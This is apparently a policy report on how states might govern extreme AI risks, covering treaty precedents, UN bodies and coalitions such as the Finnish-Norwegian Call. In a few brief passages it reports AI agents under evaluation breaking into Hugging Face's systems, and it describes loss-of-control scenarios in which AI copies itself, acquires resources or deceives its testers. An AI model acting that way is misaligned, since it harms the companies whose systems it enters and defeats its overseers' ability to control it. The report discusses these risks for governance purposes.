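Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, are the case closest to AI risk in subject and timing. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members of the CCW began with three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then decided to create a more formal group of governmental experts, open to all members.

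That group did much of what a light structure should do. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that it reached consensus on several principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support grew for a two-tier structure that would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and limit the rest. By 2025 most states had also endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" after years of argument over how much control humans should keep.

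The remaining disputes are over seemingly technical points in the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted it to cover only "lethal" weapons, but most states feared this would leave a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as selecting and attacking them, partly to keep guided missiles out. Bruun and colleagues trace these disagreements to the states' interests in a broad or narrow agreement. States find it hard to agree on a definition when they know which of their own weapons it would restrict.

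The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN meeting transcript. The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations on a binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties.

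Any of the 128 could block the proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last night, though it was published in an advocacy group's newsletter. The majority first weakened the plan from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

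The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The previous mandate, recorded by the UN (2025), was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", so in three years the agreed task has grown from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. The Swiss president of the conference thought this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC (2026)) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty.

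The majority could still change forums, as states did for landmines and the arms trade. Bruun and colleagues point out that states could move the subject to the General Assembly or outside the UN. The Assembly has already adopted three resolutions on it, and 96 states attended its two days of consultations in May 2025. Most states have preferred to stay with the CCW, probably because the main military powers belong to it. If they leave, they could have a treaty within a few years, but without the countries that are furthest ahead with the weapons.

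Talks on how states should behave in cyberspace have lasted even longer. Russia introduced the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 1998. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and the Assembly endorsed them. Russia still calls for a treaty, while most Western governments still say that existing law and the voluntary norms are enough. On autonomous weapons, however, Russia says existing law is enough. Governments evidently choose between binding and voluntary rules according to what they would have to give up under a particular rule.

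The latest UN working group on cyberspace met for five years and closed in 2025. According to Digital Watch, its final session aimed to set up a permanent mechanism for further dialogue, and the mood became celebratory as delegations accepted the text. This was an achievement for anyone who values regular contact between rivals, but it is discouraging as a route to a treaty because what began as a preliminary stage has become permanent.

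States did conclude a treaty on cybercrime, five years after the Assembly decided in December 2019 to negotiate one. It deals mostly with what criminals do, rather than with what governments do to one another, which is the subject of the stalled talks.

### How long a treaty takes

Of the seven subjects, five have a treaty text and four have a treaty in force. The ozone treaty counted here is the Montreal Protocol, because the Vienna Convention imposed no controls. The five texts took between 1.0 and 10.5 years from the first step, with a median of 4.3 years. The four treaties in force took between 2.4 and 11.8 years from the first step to enter into force, with a median of about 8 years.

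These medians understate how long the process takes because they leave out the cases that are still running. Across all seven cases, the median time to reach a text is 6.3 years. The median time to entry into force is between 8.0 and 11.8 years, depending on when, if ever, the pandemic agreement takes effect.

The cases also differ in how supporters dealt with reluctant states. With landmines, the arms trade and the nuclear ban, supporters went ahead without the states that objected, and important states remained outside. The ozone negotiators took longest but won over nearly every state, helped by support for controls from the United States, a leading producer of CFCs. On autonomous weapons and cyberspace, supporters have neither persuaded the objectors nor gone ahead without them.

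The drawback of the faster route for frontier AI is that it could leave out the United States or China. If a treaty must include both, the closest successful precedent is ozone, which was the slowest of the four.

### Forgotten failures

Seven well-known cases are not a random sample. People remember the Ottawa process because it worked, and diplomats cite it to encourage one another. The failed attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention is less well known. The Convention's members asked a group of experts to study verification in 1991, began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and gave up in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Governments also failed to agree on a forest treaty before the 1992 Rio summit, so they adopted non-binding principles, and more than thirty years later there is still no global treaty on forests.

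A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that lists of precedents include 90% of the processes that produced a treaty text but only 20% of those that did not. The five successes and two failures would then represent about 5.6 successes and 10 failures, and the true success rate would be 36% instead of 71%. The real percentages are unknown because nobody keeps a register of abandoned processes. Quiet successes are forgotten too, though probably less often.

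Together First's *How to save the world*, a study of why past attempts to reform global governance achieved so little, gives the pessimistic view some support. It found plenty of good ideas, but conflicting interests, lack of money or institutional obstacles had usually stopped them. Still, it recommends gradual changes in what states will accept, and warns that "big bang" proposals with no path to political adoption stay on the shelf. The forgotten failures therefore include ambitious plans as well as gradual ones, and the seven cases cannot show which kind fails more often.

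Choosing the starting date with hindsight creates a similar problem. Once a treaty exists, historians look for the meeting that led to it and ignore the meetings that produced no treaty. The order of events alone does not prove that the light first step caused the treaty.

### Is this too slow for AI?

After the November conference, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," ABC News reported. Three days later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that AI was changing economies, societies and security faster than institutions could adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He still wanted governments to work towards a common framework for managing AI's risks. Many people who expect very capable AI soon go further and conclude that a staged approach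 will produce a treaty too late to be useful.

If a process for AI took its first step in January 2027 and moved at the pace of each precedent, it would reach the later stages at roughly these dates:

| Pace | Treaty adopted | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 2031 | Late 2034 |
| Arms trade | 2033 | Early 2035 |
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | 2037 | Late 2038 |
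| Autonomous weapons | Not by mid-2039 | Not by mid-2039 |

Forecasts of AI progress vary nearly as much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every contributor expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The researcher Ege Erdil is at the late end. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

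On the AI Futures Project's view, no precedent is fast enough. Even at the pace of the landmine treaty, governments would adopt a text only at the end of 2027, and it would bind nobody until 2029. The first stages could still matter, but only for what they achieved directly within months, such as getting governments to warn one another about dangerous incidents or agree on tests that companies must pass before releasing a model. An incident register meant mainly to prepare for a treaty in the 2030s would be close to worthless.

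A median of 2040 would leave enough time for a treaty at the pace of any successful precedent, though at the ozone pace by only about a year. A process as slow as the one on autonomous weapons would still finish too late. There is also a 50% chance of a date earlier than the median. Erdil himself gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. In that case, a treaty at the landmine pace would also come into force too late. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen could cause a disaster even before full automation, while people still do most jobs.

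Perhaps the count should start earlier than January 2027. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Counting from then, the pace of the landmine treaty would have led to a treaty text by October 2024, which did not happen. At the pace of the Arms Trade Treaty, a treaty would be in force in late 2031.

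Skipping the early stages would save less time than the critics hope. In the four successful cases, the treaty took between 1.3 and 3.5 years to enter into force after it was adopted. If governments adopted a complete AI treaty this month and moved as fast as they did with the Montreal Protocol, it would take effect in spring 2028. So on the shortest forecasts, the objection applies to almost any broad treaty, including one that states start negotiating now.

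Governments can move faster when few of them need to agree. In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate the core of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It was in force by October. But all three governments wanted the treaty, and they had already been through nearly five years of talks and a voluntary pause in testing that collapsed in 1961. France and China refused to join. The Security Council can act even faster because its binding decisions need no ratification. It adopted Resolution 1373 on terrorism 17 days after the attacks of September 2001.

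Both shortcuts still require the leading powers to agree, but they let officials settle definitions, testing methods and draft rules before agreement is possible. Governments could then use this work if an accident or a frightening new model changes their minds. The ozone negotiators were in roughly this position in 1985.

The forecasts also depend partly on what governments do. The AI Futures Project makes an explicit exception for a deliberate slowdown, which could start without a treaty. If a few governments persuaded or required their companies to delay the most dangerous steps, they would gain time for negotiation and ratification. For anyone who takes the short forecasts seriously, a first stage that delays dangerous development by a year is more useful than one that brings a treaty forward from 2035 to 2034.

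## Which existing UN bodies could host the first steps?

Creating even a light UN body takes time. World leaders decided in September 2024 to create a UN scientific panel on AI, and its first report came out 21 months later, in July 2026. A coalition that expects very capable AI within a few years may not want to wait that long, so it has good reason to look first at existing bodies.

### How a group of states gets a process started

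Diplomats usually begin with a "group of friends", an informal club of governments interested in the same subject. It has no legal status and needs nobody's approval. Members compare positions, brief other delegations, and find out who would object to an idea before anyone drafts it. China and Zambia launched one in December 2024 on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

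If member states want the UN itself to act, one or two of them draft a resolution and invite the others to informal talks, where negotiators go through the text line by line. For a large subject, the President of the General Assembly may instead appoint two ambassadors to run the talks. The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the resolution that created the UN's two AI bodies, and the text went through at least four revised drafts.

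Most drafts then go to one of the Assembly's six main committees. Every UN member sits on all six, so a committee vote is a good guide to the full Assembly's vote, which usually follows within weeks. A draft can also go straight to the full Assembly, as the AI resolution did.

The resolution sets out what the new body may do, who belongs to it, how it takes decisions and when it must report. UN officials can rarely take on tasks outside this mandate, and states that dislike the body will watch for any attempt to do so.

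If the new body needs money, the Secretary-General's staff estimate the cost, a committee of budget specialists reviews the estimate, and the Assembly's Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, reports on it before the Assembly votes. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority under the Charter, and the Fifth Committee tries hard to reach consensus. Sponsors often avoid a budget dispute by asking the Secretary-General to do the work "within existing resources". This makes a resolution much easier to pass, but the body starts with no new money.

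### How twenty states could find a majority

Only yes and no votes count towards a majority in the Assembly, so the number a coalition needs depends on how many states stay away or abstain. When the Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted yes, 2 voted no and 2 abstained, while the other 72 took no part. In August 2025, a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States passed by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

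The table shows how many votes a coalition of 20 would have to add to its own.

| Turnout | Yes and no votes | Extra votes for a simple majority | Extra votes for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member votes yes or no | 193 | 77 | 109 |
| A contested vote with some abstentions | 150 | 56 | 80 |
| As for the AI panel | 119 | 40 | 60 |
| As for the Commonwealth resolution | 115 | 38 | 57 |

Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, so a coalition may need more votes if it presents extreme AI risk as a security problem than if it presents it as a matter of science or development. In theory 20 votes could be enough, since a decision requires only that a majority of members be present. For example, the coalition would win 20 to 1 if one state voted no and 76 others were present but abstained.

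In practice the coalition would need the support of the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates as one. If all of them were present and voted together, they could pass almost anything without other countries' votes. A coalition of 20 rich countries that attracted 30 others like them would still lose heavily to a united Group of 77.

Most of these governments want AI diplomacy to bring them help with capacity, meaning skills, data, computing power and institutions. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first AI dialogue, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition worried about extreme risks would probably have to offer some help with capacity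 to get the votes it needs, and then make sure the text still covered those risks.

Poorer members may also have lost their vote. Under the Charter, states lose their vote when their unpaid dues reach two full years of contributions, unless the Assembly makes an exception. On the day of the panel vote, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to fall below that limit.

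### Expert groups and open working groups

If the coalition wants governments to work out a text, it will normally ask for a group of governmental experts or an open-ended working group. "Open-ended" refers to who can join, not how long the group lasts.

| | Group of governmental experts | Open-ended working group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Usually 15 to 25 states, which the Secretary-General selects with regional balance | Any UN member that wants to attend |
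| Decisions | Consensus | Usually consensus, but the group can vote if its mandate allows |
| Typical output | One report with agreed principles or recommendations, after a year or two | Progress reports and recommendations, and sometimes a permanent forum or a call for treaty talks |
| Main weakness | Most states have no part in it | Talks are slow, and much of the time goes on national statements |

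The names are not always reliable, since the group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons was open to every member of its convention.

On cybersecurity, the Assembly tried both formats at once. In December 2018 it approved a Russian proposal for an open working group by 119 votes to 46 and an American proposal for a group of 25 experts by 138 to 12. Many states voted for both. Each group agreed on a report in 2021, so neither format was clearly better. Small groups can still fail to agree, as earlier cyber expert groups did in 2005 and 2017.

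A body's decision rule may matter more than its size. In August 2016, an open working group on nuclear disarmament voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend the talks that produced the nuclear ban treaty. The recommendation would have failed under a consensus rule.

An expert group would suit technical work such as defining extreme AI risks or designing a form for incident reports. But a coalition of twenty could not fill the group with its own members, because the Secretary-General has to balance the regions and would almost certainly give all five permanent members a seat. Any of the five could then block the report. In an open group with majority voting, the coalition could get a text adopted without the permanent members' support, but the leading AI states might ignore it.

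### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025 by adopting, without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies evidence, and governments and others discuss it in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot join, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Its job is to analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test models or demand information from companies.

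Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports that more than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General put forward a list of 40. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States, which objects to the Panel, asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The Panel still includes two members from the United States, as well as two from China.

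Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members first met in March 2026 and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the first full report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act on AI before the science is clear or wait until it may be too late. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, though it considers the size of this danger poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, most of them inside companies, with little evidence about which ones work.

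The report is useful to a coalition because scientists from every region, including Russia, China and Iran, put their names to it. Members agreed broadly but did not have to endorse every point. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing, according to Tanner and colleagues, that doing so would politicise the evidence. But the report does describe a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists.

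The Panel's second publication shows that it can react quickly. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's brief on the incident on 21 September. In July, the Panel had not listed such a brief among its planned topics, which suggests it can take up an urgent question without going back to the Assembly.

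The Panel's independence is in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The Panel's report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Any body that depends on donations will face such questions, and a coalition that wants to rely on the Panel's findings would do well to help fund it.

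### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to all governments and to companies, scientists and campaigners. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a place for exchanging practices and discussing the Panel's evidence, "rather than drafting binding treaties".

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

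The main official product was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging: AI could do much for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access; large gaps between countries persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet. None of the four covers loss of control or AI-assisted weapons, though the Panel had just warned about both. Shared evidence therefore does not automatically shape what diplomats agree on.

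Costa Rica made a more practical proposal in the session on safe AI. It called for "minimal viable interoperability", meaning that different countries' rules should fit together well enough for evidence to cross borders. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica wanted governments, before the 2027 session, to make progress on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and testing in several languages. This is close to the first stage that gradualists propose for extreme risks, although Costa Rica had AI in general in mind.

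Two speakers in the same session described earlier attempts at something similar. A Japanese official said that his country and Southeast Asian partners had compared their frameworks for advanced AI and found far more in common than gaps. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys said that his company had tried to match AI rules automatically and failed, partly because the same word stood for different duties. In an international technical standard, "transparency" meant that a model should be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it meant providing evidence such as system logs. He concluded that a shared vocabulary is not enough and that someone has to match the individual requirements. If he is right, the job needs months of staff work and won't fit into a two-day meeting.

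The closing session was titled "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) uses the phrase for an arrangement in which small coalitions develop standards and the UN links their work. This arrangement could not bind the United States or China, but it would give a coalition of twenty somewhere to present a register or a set of definitions and invite others to use them.

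The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the co-chairs as the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, appointed in October 2026. Resolution 79/325 requires them, unlike their predecessors, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue.

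Those consultations are probably the coalition's best opportunity among the meetings already scheduled. With five months left, a paragraph that recognises extreme risks and endorses common terms for them looks more realistic than what Camelli and de Mooij hoped for, which included a negotiated roadmap with six annexes, one of them a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

Nobody knows how long the Dialogue will last. The resolution makes it annual but schedules only the 2026 and 2027 sessions. The Assembly may decide the future of both bodies during the session that opens in September 2027. A new Secretary-General takes office in January and, as Chatham House points out, could not abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could give it less attention.

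### Other possible hosts

The Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, so it is the natural place to discuss military AI. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on that subject in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2. The committee could propose an expert group on extreme AI risks whose mandate covered weapons. However, it meets only in October and early November each year. A draft that missed the 2026 session would have to wait until late 2027, and the group would probably not meet before 2028. The committee's delegates are mostly arms-control diplomats, who tend to see a proposal in terms of which rival it would restrain.

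The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has a mandate suited to hosting some first steps. It supports the Sendai Framework, a non-binding 2015 agreement that covers disasters of any scale from natural or man-made causes, including technological and biological hazards. Governments already report their disaster losses to the office in a common format. The office could use its existing powers, without asking the General Assembly for new ones, to add AI to its guidance on hazards or help states plan for the failure of systems that many countries depend on.

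But the Sendai reporting system counts deaths, damage and economic losses after a disaster, so the Hugging Face break-in would hardly have registered. For extreme risks, such near misses are the most valuable cases to study. The office also has little expertise in frontier AI and no authority over the companies that build it. The framework runs until 2030, so states will soon have to discuss a successor, and a coalition could ask for it to include near misses.

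The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for communications technology. It has long experience of writing technical standards with companies, and it already helps run the Global Dialogue. In July 2026 it held a workshop on testing AI at its yearly summit. A commission it helped launch brings heads of state together with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The ITU could produce a common file format for AI incident reports, much as it does for other technical data.

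Such standards are voluntary unless governments write them into law. The ITU's members also disagree about how far its remit should reach beyond telecommunications, and Western governments have often resisted extending it. They would probably accept a format for reports, but they would not accept the ITU judging whether a particular model is too dangerous.

None of these bodies could take charge in an emergency. In 2021, Secretary-General Guterres proposed an emergency platform to fill that gap, and in 2023 he set out the details. The platform would have been a set of rules for quickly bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others after a "complex global shock", meaning a crisis that hits many countries and several parts of the economy at once. His examples included pandemics, large cyberattacks, a major event in outer space and unforeseen risks. The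 platform would have had no permanent staff or building. The Secretary-General would have decided when to activate it, after consulting governments and the heads of the main UN bodies.

Some governments feared that this would give the Secretary-General too much discretion or duplicate the work of existing agencies. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, states asked him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within his existing authority and in consultation with them. He can still call agency heads together and offer to coordinate. But there is no agreed trigger for an AI emergency, and nobody has decided which governments and companies would have to be on the first call.

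### Money, consensus and military AI

The UN is short of cash because members pay late or not at all. At the end of 2025 they owed a record 1.57 billion dollars in dues to the regular budget, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them of "imminent financial collapse". The Assembly had just approved 3.45 billion dollars for 2026, down from 3.72 billion the year before. The shortage is made worse by a rule that the UN must credit members for unspent money, even when it went unspent because they never paid it.

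In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the UN's new AI bodies within existing resources and invited states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported that some experts worry that money from technology firms could compromise the bodies' independence. A coalition of twenty states need not raise large sums. If a small secretariat cost $3 million a year, each member would pay $150,000. But a member could stop paying as soon as its government changed, and a register of incidents would lose much of its value if the lost funding left gaps in it.

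The habit of consensus is a different kind of drawback. The General Assembly can always vote, but it adopts most resolutions without one, and sponsors will make large concessions to avoid a vote. Two drafts of the AI resolution seem to show such a concession. In the June 2025 draft, a phrase about the "non-military domain" only described the Global Digital Compact. By the draft of 17 July, the phrase limited everything that the Panel and the Dialogue could do. That wording stayed in the final text, which passed without a vote. The consensus ended within six months, when the United States demanded a vote on the Panel's members, but by then the restriction was permanent.

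Because of this restriction, the Panel can study only some extreme risks. It can study whether a terrorist group might use AI to make a pathogen. It could not study whether a state's weapons programme might do the same, even with the same model and pathogen, because it considers chemical and biological misuse outside its mandate insofar as it concerns the military domain. It also cannot examine AI in nuclear command systems. A coalition that wanted to cover both military and non-military risks would need the First Committee or a new resolution for the military ones, and would have to combine the findings itself.

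### What could start without a new mandate

Several useful functions are within reach of bodies that already exist, provided that somebody pays for the work.

| Function | Who could begin now | What would need a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of extreme AI risks | The Panel, in a brief; governments, in the consultations before May 2027 | Formal endorsement by the General Assembly |
| Analysis of serious incidents | The Panel, using existing research | A right to obtain records from companies or states |
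| A common form for incident reports | The ITU, as a voluntary standard | A duty to report |
| National planning for AI-related disasters | The disaster-risk office, through its guidance to governments | Regular reporting of near misses under the Sendai Framework |
| Testing frontier models | No UN body; some governments have their own institutes | A UN testing body with access to models |
| Coordination in an emergency | The Secretary-General, by calling agencies together | An automatic trigger and agreed roles for states and companies |
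| Discussion of military AI | The First Committee, in its yearly session | An expert group or a working group |

The functions in the middle column all depend on voluntary cooperation. A company that briefly lost control of a model could keep quiet about it, and the Panel might never find out.

Some of the work could nevertheless begin this winter. The coalition could ask the Panel for a brief on which AI incidents count as early signs of an extreme risk, and pay for the extra staff through the UN's public list of contributions. The coalition could also draft a one-page incident form with the ITU's engineers and fill it in for a few known cases, starting with the break-in at Hugging Face. If officials from Brazil, Kenya and Japan then used the form to describe the same incident and their descriptions differed, the coalition would learn its definitions needed more work before it asked 193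 governments to adopt them.

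## What would a coalition of like-minded states run together?

A coalition that could do this work already exists on paper. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier AI with 22 signatories. The leaders agree that governments should share incident reports and coordinate testing standards, but they have not yet explained how. A think tank in Mumbai had published a much more detailed design in July.

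### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, gave his reasons a few days before the launch. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He recruited other leaders partly by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Canada's Mark Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

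*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Eleven are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Only five of the 20 countries belong to the Group of 77, whose votes the coalition would need in the General Assembly.

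The coalition had grown to 21 countries by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China, France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were still missing. France had joined by 24 September, which gave the coalition one permanent member of the Security Council. It still lacks the United States and China. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the United States opposes global controls, while China does not object to international oversight within the UN.

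The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. But companies can't impose a legal duty on themselves, so governments would have to legislate, and those best placed to do so have not signed.

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations for common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They do not specify the threshold or set a date.

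Governments with different aims could sign the same text because it used the weak verb "explore." Türkiye's foreign minister signed on 21 September, and the next day President Erdoğan told the General Assembly that a UN convention on AI was long overdue. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints.

So far the follow-up has mainly been meetings and more statements. On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General asked governments to develop a framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian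 Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. However, the summit's document is mainly a request for investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to his one-year deadline. The coalition has apparently not yet set up a register, a budget or a secretariat.

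### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) is the fullest design for what a coalition of like-minded states might run together. Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, wrote the 90-page proposal with his team and launched it in Geneva on 6 July, the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened there. The proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks is separate from the UN's Global Digital Compact and does not commit any government to anything.

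The plan covers four kinds of risk. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, AI could automate large cyberattacks, or leave so little time for decisions in nuclear command systems that someone makes a catastrophic mistake. It could help people without expert training make biological or chemical weapons. It could run influence campaigns large enough to undermine elections and public trust. And highly autonomous systems could permanently escape human control, for example by copying themselves, acquiring resources or deceiving the people who test them.

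Governments will probably find manipulation the hardest of these to define together, because they disagree about which campaigns manipulate the public and which inform it. Manipulation also fits the idea of a disaster from which societies could not recover less well than the others do. The ICT4Peace Foundation's press note, *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, narrows the aim of the minimum safeguards to preventing AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and preventing irreversible loss of control.

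Waslekar's team proposes five "pillars".

| Pillar | What members would do | Could they start without a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Accord on extreme risks | Agree on uses and systems that nobody should allow | Yes, as a political declaration; an enforceable ban needs national laws or a treaty |
| Risk protocol | Use common standards to identify and manage frontier risks | Yes, through their own testing institutes |
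| Incident exchange | Share reports of failures, near misses and vulnerabilities | Yes, for whatever companies and governments choose to report |
| Insurance facility | Insure high-risk systems whose developers meet safety standards | Partly; members would have to put up money, and might have to make insurance compulsory |
| Two-key approval | Require both the developer and an independent body to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models | Only where national law allows somebody to refuse |

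The Strategic Foresight Group wants the pillars to work as one system, with shared definitions and compatible standards but no central global regulator. Countries would keep their own rules and agree only on a minimum. An "accord" could be anything from a declaration to a treaty. At the launch, Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons explained how arms control treaties could inspire the Compact. A coalition that wanted to move in stages could start with the protocol and the exchange, since these need the least new law.

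The case for the plan depends on the claim that the major powers are already converging. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* makes the same argument, citing frontier-risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance in the EU and India. In the United States, Congress and about a dozen state legislatures have been debating capability thresholds and reporting rules.

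But governments with similar domestic rules may not accept common ones. The think tank's press note names eight powers as examples of convergence: Brazil, China, the EU, India, South Africa, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. When Finland and Norway offered all of them a fairly mild text eleven weeks later, only South Africa, the Emirates and the EU (through the Commission) were signatories at launch.

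### How the pillars would work

According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the accord would declare some things unacceptable, including AI that enables the development or use of weapons of mass destruction and AI capable of causing an irreversible loss of control. Members would have to agree on how much help counts as "enabling", since a general-purpose model that teaches chemistry well will help a few dangerous people a little. They would also know which companies' models each possible definition would exclude. The talks on autonomous weapons stalled over definitions for this same reason.

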